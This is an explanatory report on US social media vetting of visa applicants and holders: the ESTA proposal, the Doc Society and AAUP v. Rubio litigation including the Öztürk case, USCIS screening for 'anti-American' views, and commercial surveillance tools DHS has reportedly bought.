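The proposal has moved slowly. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *CBP Proposes Broader ESTA Data Collection to Include Social Media* (2025) explains that the proposal is an "information collection request" under the paperwork law rather than a formal rulemaking. CBP still has to review the comments it received by 9 February 2026, publish another notice and obtain OIRA's approval. In March, Milliken expected CBP to publish that notice by April and thought the requirement might take effect by the middle of the year.

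By May CBP was considering a narrower requirement. Travel Weekly's *U.S. considers revised approach to social media screening of foreign travelers* (2026) reports that Matt Davies, an executive director in CBP's field operations office, described a "waterfall approach" at a travel industry conference. How much social media information a visitor had to provide would depend on their earlier answers. "It's not focused on everyone," he said. He told the conference that the agency was working through 2,000 comments. A follow-up notice would give the public another chance to comment. Nothing would change before the football World Cup in June, and probably not until late 2026 at the earliest.

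That notice had not appeared by 3 December 2026, when van der Velde searched the Federal Register. The budget office's public history of the form had no entry later than March 2025. The social media question on the ESTA form is therefore still optional.

The waterfall would spare most visitors, but much depends on which answers trigger the further questions. A trigger such as past trips to certain countries, or relatives there, would select people by background before anyone had looked at their posts. The travel industry objects for financial reasons. The World Travel & Tourism Council, which represents the industry, warned in January that the original plan could cut visitor spending by up to $15.7 billion in 2026. Van der Velde traces that figure to the council's "high-impact scenario" and a survey of 4,563 travellers, so it is an estimate based on what people said they would do.

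### *Doc Society v. Rubio*

In December 2019, Doc Society and the International Documentary Association, two organisations that support documentary film-makers, filed the main court challenge to the 2019 rule. Both work with film-makers abroad, some of whom use pseudonyms for safety, and rely on social media to find projects and partners.

They alleged that the rule was already silencing these people. Some had stopped discussing politics online, others had decided not to apply for visas, and one member living in the Midwest had reviewed three years of activity and deleted posts critical of the administration. The organisations said they had lost information and collaborators as a result. They argued that the rule violated the First Amendment, which protects speech and association, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary or unauthorised agency decisions.

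In August 2023 the District Court dismissed the case, though it accepted that the organisations had standing. Its reasoning on the Administrative Procedure Act concerned the word "necessary". Congress allows the State Department to ask visa applicants for additional information "necessary" to identify them and enforce immigration law. The court agreed that the word sets a real limit. But judges would have to second-guess how officials enforce the law in individual cases to decide whether handles were necessary, and the court held that this was a matter for the executive.

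The First Amendment claim depended heavily on where the speaker was. On the court's reading of Supreme Court precedent, foreign citizens outside US territory have no First Amendment rights. Suppose that Ana, a doctoral student in Boston, plans to visit her family in Brazil and will need a new visa to return. If she deletes posts before she leaves, to be safe, she still has First Amendment rights, though she won't when she fills in the form in São Paulo. The court found that the complaint plausibly described people in her position, and that the rule therefore burdened protected speech. It rejected a separate argument that Americans have a general right to hear more from unidentified foreigners.

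Ordinarily, a burden of this kind would trigger "exacting scrutiny", which requires the government to justify it. The District Court said it would probably have let the case proceed under that test. But because the rule was a condition of entering the country, the court applied a much more deferential standard, which the Supreme Court developed in cases about admitting foreigners. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court held that judges should accept a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for excluding someone without weighing it against the speech at stake. The District Court found that the disclosure rule met the deferential standard because it was rationally connected to legitimate interests.

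The doubts inside the intelligence agencies would hardly have mattered under such a lenient standard, because the government did not have to prove the handles were useful. The Knight Institute published the counterterrorism centre's assessment only after the dismissal.

The appeals court ruled on different grounds and did not reach the constitutional question. On 27 June 2025, in *Doc Society v. Marco Rubio*, Judge Childs (2025) wrote for a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit that the organisations lacked standing. The panel was willing to assume that the rule had injured them, but said they had not alleged that striking it down would help. Consular officers could still ask individual applicants for their handles under other regulations, and that possibility might or might not keep film-makers just as quiet. The complaint did not address this point, so the court could not tell.

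The panel reversed the finding on standing, vacated the rest of the 2023 decision and sent the case back, leaving the lower court to decide whether to allow an amended complaint. The District Court's First Amendment analysis therefore no longer has force as a judgment, but the panel did not hold that the 2019 rule was lawful. It also did not rule on the State Department's instruction to students, issued the same month, to open their profiles, because the case concerned only the question on the visa forms.

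The court was right that the complaint had a gap, but the gap looks fairly easy to fill. A question that every applicant must answer is likely to worry people more than one an officer might ask, and some members could presumably have sworn that they would post freely again without the rule. The organisations did not fill the gap, and the Knight Institute's *Doc Society v. Rubio* page now lists the case as concluded.

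Changes since June 2025 have made the problem worse for future plaintiffs. Officers now review the accounts of every student, H-1B worker and foreign journalist who applies, so removing the question from the form would no longer stop the government from reading their posts. Plaintiffs in those groups would probably have to challenge both the form and the review.

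## "Catch and Revoke": cancelling the visas of people already in the United States

In March 2025 senior State Department officials told a reporter that they would use artificial intelligence to find foreign students who appeared to support Hamas, the Palestinian group that attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and cancel their visas. The effort, called "Catch and Revoke", included AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, according to Axios' *Scoop*. One official said a post could be grounds for revocation if it appeared to endorse the attack and looked "pro-Hamas".

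The best evidence of what happened next comes from a lawsuit that the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association filed on 25 March 2025, with the Knight Institute among their lawyers. At a nine-day trial that July, officials had to explain under oath how they had chosen people to deport. *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025), the trial judge's 161-page decision, reconstructs the procedure from their testimony and internal papers. Its findings of fact describe work by analysts and officials and name no AI system.

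### From a list of names to an arrest

Early in March, leaders of ICE's Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) told its Office of Intelligence to look into campus protesters and report possible violations of the law. Peter Hatch, who had run the office since 2019, testified that nobody had asked him to review protests before. His analysts were to look for violence, incitement, obstruction and support for terrorist organisations, but nobody defined that last category for them.

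Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Hatch had not heard of the site until department leaders told him to review its list of more than 5,000 people. Other names came from Betar US, a pro-Israel activist group, and from HSI's leadership, which had apparently received some from the office of the White House "border czar", Tom Homan. Young did not decide whether Canary Mission's profiles were accurate.

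Hatch said a small group of analysts would have needed about six months to get through 5,000 names, which he knew would be unacceptable. HSI therefore moved analysts from counterterrorism, counterintelligence, cyber and trade cases to a "Tiger Team", its usual term for a group doing urgent work. They searched public and non-public sources and wrote up their results in standard HSI intelligence reports called "reports of analysis". Normally they would have written one on everyone they reviewed, but because there were so many names, they wrote only about people who had taken part in protests. They produced between 100 and 200 reports, covering fewer than 5 percent of the names.

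HSI's National Security Division then turned reports into referral letters to the State Department. Andre Watson, the division's head, signed the letters but did not write them. He approved every referral that reached him, according to the plaintiffs' appeal brief, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026).

At the State Department, the letters went to John Armstrong, the most senior official in the Bureau of Consular Affairs. His options depended on the person's immigration status. Suppose Ana, the Brazilian doctoral student, has joined a protest. If she has a student visa, Armstrong can cancel it himself, because the law allows a consular officer or the Secretary of State to revoke a visa at any time, at their discretion. That provision contains no exception for lawful speech. Once the visa is revoked, the government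 can start deporting her.

If Ana has a green card, the department must rely on the foreign-policy removal ground, 8 U.S.C. 1227(a)(4)(C). The Secretary must have reasonable ground to believe that her presence or activities would have potentially serious foreign policy consequences. Congress generally barred removal for beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States, unless the Secretary personally determines that the person's presence would compromise a "compelling" foreign policy interest.

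This provision dates from 1990, and officials had hardly ever used it. When a court in New Jersey asked for its history, the government produced four cases from before 2025, two from 1995 and one each from 1997 and 1999. None concerned speech inside the United States. In the first memo to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, on 8 March, Armstrong wrote that the department knew of no earlier use and that courts might examine the basis for this one.

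After a decision, the State Department informed DHS. ICE could then issue an administrative arrest warrant, which its own officers sign and no judge reviews.

### Which parts were automated

People wrote the reports, letters and memos, made the decisions and carried out the arrests. Nothing in Young's findings shows that software did any of this. The analysts may well have used search tools to get through thousands of names in a few weeks, but Young specifies only what kinds of sources they consulted.

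The analysts also had less need for a classifier than the Axios story implied, because Canary Mission had already picked out people for their opinions and collected the evidence in profiles. A private list made the selection that a program would otherwise have made, using criteria that the government had not set. Any mistakes in the list would have reached the analysts much as a program's false positives would.

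The officials who spoke to Axios may still have been right. The trial examined referrals that began at DHS, and the plaintiffs obtained the files of only five people. The State Department could have run its own review of student accounts, which would be consistent with the number of revocations. On 27 March 2025 Rubio said that the department might already have revoked more than 300 visas, which is more than the total number of protest reports HSI produced. Some of the revocations that were not based on HSI reports probably came from police records. In April Rubio said that most of the student visa cancellations then in the news had nothing to do with his department, and that DHS was acting on offences such as drunk driving.

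A cable sent to more than 200 diplomatic posts on 28 February also suggests a more ordinary kind of automation. Titled "Catch and Revoke: National Security Through Timely Processing of Visa Systems Messages", it told consular officers to monitor visa holders through the government's law enforcement systems and generally to revoke the visas of those they caught misusing them. The "systems messages" were probably database alerts, such as notice of an arrest. Using software to match a new police record to a visa holder is much simpler than using it to judge whether a post is "pro-Hamas". By May, revocations had at least doubled compared with the same weeks of 2024, according to a follow-up cable.

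The central claim in the Axios story therefore remains unconfirmed. The public still does not know which program, if any, the State Department used on students' accounts, what it searched for, or whether anyone lost a visa because of it.

### What counted as supporting terrorists

Hatch testified that his analysts looked for "indicators", such as statements backing a terrorist leader or donations to an affiliated organisation. They did not judge whether these amounted to support for terrorism. Watson's division passed the reports on. Armstrong relied solely on the referral letters and reports when he recommended action against the first two people, and Rubio wrote in a memo on a later case that he deferred to DHS, as the investigating department. Each office could therefore assume that another had decided whether the evidence showed support for terrorism.

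Armstrong had received no guidance on what antisemitism meant. He told the court that society had "a common understanding" of it, and that people who claimed to oppose only Israel were often hiding hostility to Jews. But according to the State Department's own website, targeting Israel could be antisemitic, while criticism similar to that made of any other country could not.

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary of his testimony, Armstrong thought that denouncing Zionism, calling Israel an "apartheid state" or a "racist endeavor", and calling for divestment from Israel could each be grounds for deportation. He also thought that criticism of the Trump administration's policy towards Israel was relevant to whether someone could be removed. When Young asked Maureen Smith, a senior adviser at the department, whether a student could lose their visa for a nonviolent protest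 alone, she called it a difficult question. She was not sure that such a protest would be a problem, unless it supported terrorism.

Any software the department used would also have needed a definition of "pro-Hamas". As with the classifier ICE wanted in 2017, testing would not have exposed a bad definition. A program trained on Armstrong's understanding of the term would flag a call for divestment, and its developers would count that as a correct result.

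### The case of Rümeysa Öztürk

Öztürk, a Turkish citizen, was a doctoral student at Tufts University, near Boston. In March 2024 she and several other students published an opinion article in the student newspaper. The article criticised the university's president for rejecting student senate resolutions and urged Tufts to disclose its investments and sell those in companies with ties to Israel. It referred to "credible accusations" against Israel, including deliberate starvation and "plausible genocide".

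Canary Mission posted a profile of Öztürk on 6 February 2025. HSI's report of 17 March recorded no criminal history. The analysts attached the profile, the article, and a news story about Tufts suspending a different group, Students for Justice in Palestine, over signs that showed weapons and called for an "intifada". Nothing in that story concerned Öztürk, and the analysts could not find pictures of the signs.

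Watson connected these documents in a referral letter of 21 March. Öztürk belonged to Graduate Students for Palestine, which had joined the suspended group in rejecting the university's response to the resolutions. Watson concluded that her actions and associations might harm US foreign policy by making the campus hostile to Jewish students and signalling support for terrorists, and asked the State Department to consider either making a foreign-policy finding or revoking her visa.

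Stuart Wilson, a deputy assistant secretary, reviewed the file that day. He wrote that DHS had provided no evidence that Öztürk had engaged in antisemitic activity, publicly supported terrorism, or taken part in anything that led to the other group's suspension. The information did not establish any ground for finding her ineligible for a visa. He nevertheless recommended revoking it "silently", with notice to DHS, because Armstrong had the discretion to do so on the "totality of the circumstances".

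Armstrong approved the revocation the same day. He testified that he had thought "long and hard" about it, and Young believed him. Armstrong had written "actions, not words" in his notes, and he explained that the actions were protesting against Tufts' relationship with Israel and associating with certain groups. Young wrote in his decision that the First Amendment covers expressive conduct as well as words. He found no evidence that Öztürk had done anything beyond co-writing the article, criticising Israel, and belonging to a group that had taken the same side as the suspended group.

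Human review, which agencies often cite as the safeguard against bad flags, can protect someone only if the rules give the reviewer's doubts some weight. In this case, a reviewer read the file and recorded that the evidence was missing. His objection made no difference because revoking a visa did not require the evidence he had looked for.

On 25 March plain-clothes agents stopped Öztürk on a street in Somerville, Massachusetts, and handcuffed her. They drove her through New Hampshire to Vermont, and ICE flew her to a detention centre in Louisiana the next day. For almost 24 hours she could not speak to a lawyer or tell anyone where she was. When reporters asked Rubio what she had done, he talked about students who vandalise universities, harass other students and take over buildings, though her file contained no record of her doing any of these things.

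A federal judge in Vermont noted that the article was the only specific act the government had cited against her. On 7 May 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ordered ICE to return her to Vermont, and the judge released her on bail two days later. In December another federal judge ordered the government to restore her record in the student visa database. An immigration judge ended the deportation case in January 2026 after finding that DHS had not proved she was removable. By August 2026 the Knight Institute described her as a former Tufts student.

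### Khalil, Mahdawi and Khan Suri

The State Department decided the other main cases just as quickly. In each of the four, its decision came within five days of the HSI report.

| Person | Status in March 2025 | HSI report | State Department decision | Arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud Khalil | Permanent resident | 6 March | Foreign-policy finding, 8 March | 8 March |
| Badar Khan Suri | Exchange visa | 10 March | Foreign-policy finding, 15 March | 17 March |
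| Mohsen Mahdawi | Permanent resident | 12 March | Foreign-policy finding, 15 March | 14 April |
| Rümeysa Öztürk | Student visa | 17 March | Visa revocation, 21 March | 25 March |

Khalil, who is married to an American, had negotiated on behalf of student protesters at Columbia University. The referral letter said he had led disruptive protests, including one where others handed out leaflets written by Hamas. Neither the letter nor the report showed that he had distributed any himself, though the White House press secretary later said he had. A federal judge in New Jersey ruled that the foreign-policy ground was probably too vague to apply to him, and he left detention in June 2025. In January 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the New Jersey court had no jurisdiction over his challenge. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals in deportation cases for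 the Justice Department, has since ruled against him. In August 2026 he asked the Fifth Circuit to overturn the board's decision.

The allegations against Mahdawi, another Columbia student, went beyond his opinions. Armstrong's memo repeated a claim that he had told protesters to push a group of pro-Israel students. The referral letter also cited the slogan "From the river to the sea" and a poem attributed to him that praised a woman who took part in a 1978 massacre in Israel. Armstrong told Rubio that DHS had no sign that Mahdawi had given material support to terrorism. Agents arrested him at an immigration office in Vermont just after he had taken, and apparently passed, his citizenship test.

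Khan Suri was a researcher at Georgetown University. His American wife is the daughter of Ahmed Yousef, whom the department described as a senior Hamas figure. HSI said Khan Suri spread Hamas propaganda online. It cited a think tank's website, an Instagram post by someone who claimed to be connected with the think tank, and Khan Suri's own articles and posts. Armstrong's bureau looked for further public evidence of antisemitic conduct and found none.

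Federal judges released Khan Suri and Mahdawi on bail in spring 2025, and the appeals courts refused to suspend those orders. In Khan Suri's case, the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit noted that the government did not contest a finding that it had detained him in retaliation for his speech. The Second Circuit ruled again in Mahdawi's case on 21 July 2026, and the Fourth Circuit ruled again in Khan Suri's on 23 July. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites both rulings when discussing whether district courts may hear such cases.

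### The judgment and the appeal

Young ruled for the academics on 30 September 2025. He found that Rubio and the Secretary of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem, had intended to target a few people publicly to frighten others into silence. Several professors had testified that they had stopped publishing, protesting or travelling. Young called the targeting viewpoint discrimination, meaning that the government treated speech worse because of the opinion it expressed, and held that it violated the First Amendment. He did not accept that the government had a policy of deporting everyone with pro-Palestinian views.

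Young also ruled that the officials had broken the Administrative Procedure Act by changing policy without explanation. A 2021 DHS memo had told officers that a noncitizen's exercise of First Amendment rights should never be a factor in enforcement. He rejected one of the academics' claims, holding that the officials' public threats were evidence of the policy but not a separate constitutional violation, because they were not aimed specifically at the plaintiffs.

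The government's witnesses all denied that an ideological deportation policy existed. Rubio argued publicly that nobody has a right to a visa, and that officials may revoke one if they learn facts that would have led them to refuse it. Armstrong stressed the consequences of missing a real threat, citing the Boston Marathon bombing and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Government lawyers accepted that foreigners in the country have some First Amendment protection, but in an April 2025 filing quoted by The Harvard Crimson, they accused the plaintiffs of confusing the amendment's application "at all to aliens" with its "applying in full to them".

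Rubio's argument is strongest for visas, because Congress gave officials very broad discretion to revoke them. It is weaker for Khalil and Mahdawi, who held green cards. The Secretary could not cancel those at his discretion, and Congress had written a specific safeguard for lawful speech that applied to both men. Armstrong's concern about missed threats is a reason to investigate people, but the investigation of Öztürk had already found nothing.

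At a hearing on 15 January 2026, Young declined to impose a broad injunction, as Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot* (2026) reported. His order of 22 January declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. It also imposed what he called a "remedial sanction", which would let members of the two associations quickly challenge adverse changes to their immigration status. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (No. 26-1141) and asked it to pause only the sanction. The plaintiffs did not object, and the court granted the request on 7 April. The declaration and the order setting the policy aside remain in effect.

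Their practical value is doubtful because the government, which says there never was a policy, can also say that the order leaves it free to act as before. The plaintiffs have therefore filed their own appeal for an injunction. ACLU of Maine's *AAUP v. Rubio* (2026) adds that relief confined to members would require the associations to give the government their membership lists, which could itself frighten people away from joining.

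On appeal, the government mainly argues that the professors' fears are "subjective" and "unreasonable", as quoted in the plaintiffs' brief. It says that nobody has acted against them and that no injury is "certainly impending". It also argues that immigration law bars district courts from hearing such a case, and that a ruling would not remove the fear because officials would still have "valid immigration statutes that have been in effect for decades".

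That last point resembles the argument that defeated the film-makers in *Doc Society v. Rubio*, who had not alleged that striking down one rule would make anyone speak more freely. The academics have better evidence, because one of their witnesses, Nadje Al-Ali of Brown University, testified that she would resume her travel, research and public writing if the policy ended. According to the plaintiffs, the government has not contested any of Young's factual findings, so the appeal depends on questions of law.

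The government filed its last brief on 29 October 2026 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Government's Response and Reply*, 2026). By late November the court had not set a date for oral argument (Knight First Amendment Institute, *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*). Another federal judge, Noël Wise, had meanwhile reached a similar conclusion, as Spitalniak reported in August (*Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*, 2026).

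### From campus protesters to 55 million visa holders

A State Department cable of 25 March 2025 told consular officers to screen the social media of some visa holders as well as applicants. In August the department described much wider monitoring, telling the Associated Press that all of the more than 55 million foreigners with valid US visas were subject to "continuous vetting". It said it looked for signs of ineligibility, such as overstays, crime or support for terrorism, and would revoke visas where it found them. The Associated Press reported that the reviews would include social media accounts.

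The department cannot have meant that people would check all 55 million visa holders by hand. Hatch expected a list of about 5,000 names to occupy a small team for six months, and 55 million is 11,000 times as many. Continuous vetting on that scale is feasible if it means using computers to compare visa records every day with new entries in police and immigration databases. Searching everyone's posts would be much harder. Some visas last ten years, and the department did not require applicants to give account names until May 2019, so in 2025 it would have lacked them for many holders. The 55 million figure is best read as the number of people whose visas the department claims to keep under review, not the number whose posts a person or program has examined.

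The department has also revoked visas over opinions with no connection to Israel or Hamas. On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Young's judgment, it announced on X that it had cancelled the visas of six people for their comments on the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist shot at a Utah university the month before. They came from Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Mexico, Paraguay and South Africa. The posts it quoted insulted Kirk or welcomed his death, and none expressed support for a terrorist organisation.

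Software may have had little to do with finding them. The day after the shooting, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau invited X users to bring such comments by foreigners to his attention. As with Canary Mission, members of the public could do the searching, and the department needed only the discretion to revoke visas.

The Knight First Amendment Institute says that by mid-2026 the administration was also using its foreign-policy legal arguments against noncitizens who criticised social media companies it favoured or candidates it supported in foreign elections.

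## Screening for "anti-American" views at USCIS, and the software agencies buy

The State Department can cancel Ana's student visa. To stay and work after her doctorate, she will also need USCIS to approve a work permit and later a green card. In 2025 USCIS told its officers to count certain opinions against applicants like her and to look for those opinions on social media.

### How an opinion can cost someone a green card

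On 9 April 2025 USCIS announced that it would begin treating "antisemitic activity on social media as grounds for denying immigration benefit requests". Clayton and Jude (2026) quote that notice in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, the government's main brief in a lawsuit by three unions. They write that by the end of the month USCIS was promoting a "robust social media vetting program" aimed at national security and public safety risks, and that on 19 August it extended the programme to everyone applying for a discretionary benefit.

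Many immigration benefits are discretionary, meaning that an applicant must first meet the legal requirements, and then an officer decides whether the person deserves approval. The second stage applies to most green card applications, changes of status and extensions of stay, according to JURIST's *US immigration officers told to scrutinize applicants for ‘anti-American’ views*. Officers have long weighed an applicant's conduct, family ties, immigration history and humanitarian needs at that stage. An officer could refuse Ana even if she had a job offer, a clean record and every required document.

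USCIS's policy alert *Clarifying Discretionary Factors in Certain Immigration Benefit* changed what goes into that weighing. It told officers to give "significant negative discretionary weight" to cases where someone had "endorsed, promoted, supported, or otherwise espoused" the views of a terrorist group, including cases where someone supports or promotes anti-American ideologies. In the accompanying news release, USCIS (2025) called anti-American activity "an overwhelmingly negative factor in any discretionary analysis". This wording is stronger because enough favorable evidence can outweigh a significant factor, but it is hard to see what would outweigh an overwhelming one.

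The policy took effect immediately and covered pending applications, as Asian Journal's *USCIS adds anti-Americanism to immigration screening in discretionary cases* reported. USCIS could therefore deny an application over a post written years before it announced the policy.

The argument for the policy starts from the statute. In *USCIS Consider AntiAmericanism Antisemitism and Terrorist Activity When Adjudicating Certain*, an article for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, Jacobs (2025) points out that Congress often wrote that the agency "may" approve an application, which gives it discretion even when the applicant is eligible. Officers have to exercise that discretion, and published guidance at least tells applicants what the agency will hold against them. This is a good reason to publish criteria, but a weaker defence of criteria that leave applicants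 guessing which posts they cover.

### A definition borrowed from citizenship law

Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS to begin screening noncitizens’ social media activity for antisemitism* reports that USCIS refers officers to section 313(a) of the Immigration and Nationality Act for the meaning of "anti-American". The agency did not write its own definition, and JURIST notes that section 313(a) does not clearly define the term either.

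Congress wrote section 313(a) during the Cold War to bar members of communist and other totalitarian parties from becoming citizens. It also bars people who advocate overthrowing the US government by force, killing its officials, sabotage, the unlawful destruction of property or the doctrines of "world communism". Most of these categories are much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "anti-American".

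Suppose an officer reads three of Ana's posts on X. In the first, she calls American policy in Latin America imperialist. Section 313(a) does not cover that, since criticising a government is different from advocating its violent overthrow, but an officer who relied on the everyday sense of "anti-American" might well count it. In the second, she shares a campaign message from the Communist Party of Brazil, a legal party that has held ministries in elected governments. Sharing the message does not make her a member, but the officer would have to decide whether it amounts to advocating communist doctrine. In the third, she jokes about burning down the immigration office after a long wait, which, read literally, advocates destroying property.

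A strict reading of section 313(a) would clear Ana on the first post and probably on the other two. But USCIS also uses several broader expressions. The August release, as quoted in the UAW complaint, includes the line "America's benefits should not be given to those who despise the country". A person can despise a country without advocating anything section 313(a) mentions.

### The training materials and their examples

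Press reports in April 2026 described internal training materials that showed how USCIS wanted officers to apply the policy. The New York Times reported on them first, according to The Standing (2026), a website that summarised its article. DHS and USCIS had not published the materials, as IBTimes UK's *DHS Training Materials Say Posting 'Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine'* pointed out, so the public knows them only through journalists' descriptions.

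The materials reportedly gave three posts as examples of "questionable speech":

- a graphic with the words "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine" and a crossed-out Israeli flag
- a map on which someone had replaced the name "Israel" with "Palestine"
- a post suggesting that Israelis should "taste what people in Gaza are tasting"

These posts differ a lot. The graphic condemns a state's actions in terms that people also use about Russia or Iran. The map may deny that Israel should exist, though its author may have been illustrating a claim about history rather than making a demand. The last post wishes suffering on people because of their nationality, and some readers would take it as a call for violence. An officer who learns from these examples to put all three in one category may miss the differences that matter most for judging whether someone is dangerous.

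The materials also list desecrating the American flag and supporting "subversive" ideologies as factors that could count against an applicant, according to Human Rights Voices' *Antisemites need not apply, US says of aliens seeking green cards*. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects burning the flag as political protest. The government could not jail Ana for burning a flag in protest, but under this guidance an officer could cite it when refusing her a green card.

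The Standing also reports that officers must send every case of "potential anti-American and/or antisemitic conduct or ideology" to their managers and the agency's general counsel's office. This could protect applicants, because a lawyer might notice that a post falls outside section 313(a), but it also means an ambiguous post is enough to take a file out of the normal queue. In the Öztürk case, the State Department's own reviewer found that the evidence was missing, and Öztürk still lost her visa. Whether legal review at USCIS helps applicants therefore depends on whether the lawyers can clear them as well as approve refusals.

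### The disputed definition of antisemitism

Executive Order 14188 reaffirms a definition of antisemitism that the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body, adopted in 2016 as a "non-legally binding working definition". Its central sentence describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". Eleven examples follow, several of them about Israel, such as calling the existence of a State of Israel a racist endeavour. Under the definition, criticism of Israel similar to criticism of other countries is not antisemitic, and readers must take the overall context into account.

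Supporters value the examples because hostility to Jews often takes the form of hostility to Israel, and an official without guidance might miss it. Critics reply that the examples also catch ordinary political argument. The UAW complaint notes that the definition's lead drafter, the American lawyer Kenneth Stern, has repeatedly objected to its use for punishing protected political speech. Stern says he drafted it mainly to help researchers count antisemitic incidents consistently across countries. Misjudging a borderline post slightly distorts such a count, but in an immigration decision it may seriously harm the applicant.

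The 2019 order used the definition more narrowly than immigration vetting does. It required agencies to consider the definition when enforcing Title VI, the civil rights law against discrimination in federally funded programmes such as universities. Those cases already involve some conduct, such as an assault or an exclusion, and the definition helps an investigator decide whether prejudice against Jews motivated it. Under the USCIS policy, an officer can count a statement against its author even if no such conduct occurred.

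The crossed-out flag probably needs more context before anyone could call it antisemitic under the definition. The map comes closer to one of the examples. A program trained to apply the definition would need the same context, much of which is outside the post.

### 12,502 checks and 3.5 million handles

USCIS reported completing 12,502 individual social media checks in fiscal year 2025, a figure that Clayton and Jude take from the unions' complaint. The agency decides millions of applications a year, and this figure amounts to about 50 checks per working day.

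The unions can hardly be right to describe all these checks as searches for statements of anti-American ideology, unless USCIS counted only those made under its new policy. The fiscal year ran from October 2024 to September 2025, and USCIS added reviews for anti-American activity only on 19 August, six weeks before the year ended. The figure also doesn't show how many checks turned up anything, or how many applicants lost a benefit as a result. It is best read as a measure of how much vetting the agency was doing before it had most applicants' handles.

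USCIS can now do many more checks. In February 2026, the White House budget office approved a collection of social media handles that USCIS estimates will cover about 3.5 million responses a year, 280 times the number of checks in 2025. The unions allege that USCIS requires handles from all benefit applicants and from the US citizens who petition for them. USCIS's own plan covered only nine forms, but a citizen's name and accounts can still enter the file of a foreign spouse or parent.

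USCIS can collect an applicant's social media handle without anyone looking at the account. At the staffing cost of the 2016 refugee pilots, $48.70 per application, checking 3.5 million people would cost about $170 million a year. Like CBP with its ESTA proposal, USCIS can keep most checks shallow, choose a minority of applicants for closer reading, or use software for the first reading. It may work this out at its new vetting centre in Atlanta, for which it has promised artificial intelligence.

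### Five products and what they do

Public records and press investigations have linked five commercial products to DHS. Several are more useful for finding a person than for judging what the person thinks.

Babel X, made by the Virginia company Babel Street, has the clearest connection to screening travellers. An officer can enter a name, email address or phone number and get back social media posts, employment history and the identifiers that advertisers attach to mobile phones. In 2023 Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported on an internal CBP privacy document about the tool and said CBP was using it to screen travellers, including refugees, asylum seekers and US citizens.

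ShadowDragon's SocialNet starts with a detail such as a username and maps a person's other accounts and contacts. The company advertises coverage of more than 200 websites and services, and ICE has been a customer. A tool like this could connect Ana's pseudonymous X account to her real name if she used the same email address for both. It could also mistakenly connect her to a stranger with a similar username.

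Tangles compiles information about a person from the open and less accessible parts of the web into a single profile. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies developed it, and the American company Penlink now sells it. In 2025, ICE bought access to Tangles and Webloc, a companion product that shows where mobile phones have been. Together, they are mostly useful for locating people.

Fivecast ONYX, an Australian product, comes closest to judging attitudes. In 2023 the technology site 404 Media reported that CBP had bought it and that Fivecast's advertising claimed the software could detect "sentiment and emotion" in posts. Even if the software detected anger perfectly, it would not show whether a person was angry at a country, a war or a company.

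Zignal, from the Californian company Zignal Labs, monitors social media posts for events and topics. The company advertises that its software analyses billions of posts a day. The Lever, an investigative news site, reported in October 2025 that ICE had arranged to spend $5.7 million on it. An agency can use this kind of tool to find people who posted about a slogan or a protest, whereas a visa check starts with an applicant.

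A contract shows only that an agency paid for access to a tool, while a privacy document can show how the agency intended to use the tool and on whom. To prove that a product affected a decision, an outsider would need something from the case itself, such as a search record or an officer's note. The evidence on Babel X goes beyond payment to intended use, because the CBP document concerns vetting. No public case file shows that any of the five products led an officer to refuse a visa, a green card or a work permit.

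DHS's 2025 AI inventory, still the best official evidence, shows that CBP has automated much of the searching but not that its tool scores people by opinion. But an analyst could get much the same result by searching for a slogan.

The unions seem unsure which agency uses which tools. In Clayton and Jude's summary of the unions' complaint, outside tools serve DHS, certain of its components "and/or State". This uncertainty is partly due to how little agencies disclose, but the allegation that artificial intelligence is searching for disfavoured opinions across the whole programme goes further than the public evidence.

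### Round-the-clock monitoring at ICE

ICE has also looked for people to operate such tools. In October 2025 WIRED reported on planning documents for a contract that would place nearly 30 analysts at two ICE centres, in Vermont and southern California, with the California team working around the clock. Analysts would search social media and commercial databases for people ICE wanted to find and pass leads to officers in the field, within half an hour in the most urgent cases. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* lists a DHS solicitation of 2 October 2025 for investigative and analytical services to support ICE operations, probably for the same contract.

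ICE was asking companies what they could offer, so the documents show that it intended to have a team of analysts, not that one was already working. The documents also concern enforcement. Most of the people the analysts looked for would already be ICE targets, and the analysts would usually be trying to find out where someone lives rather than whether that person holds anti-American views.

The plan departs from ICE's 2018 assurance that it would not use automated search tools to generate leads. The unions now allege that ICE wants online surveillance tools "to generate leads and create dossiers". Clayton and Jude do not deny this in their brief, but respond that the complaint identifies no resulting immigration action.

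The tracking project also lists a $30 million award to the data company Palantir in April 2025 for ImmigrationOS, which the project calls a surveillance platform for ICE. ImmigrationOS is mainly for combining government records and managing cases. It could make a flagged post more consequential by linking it to an address and a visa record, but the award is not evidence that the software reads posts.

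### *UAW v. State Department*

The United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued on 16 October 2025 in federal court in the Southern District of New York. The UAW alone has about 120,000 members in higher education, many of them graduate students and researchers. The unions' lawyers include the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Muslim Advocates.

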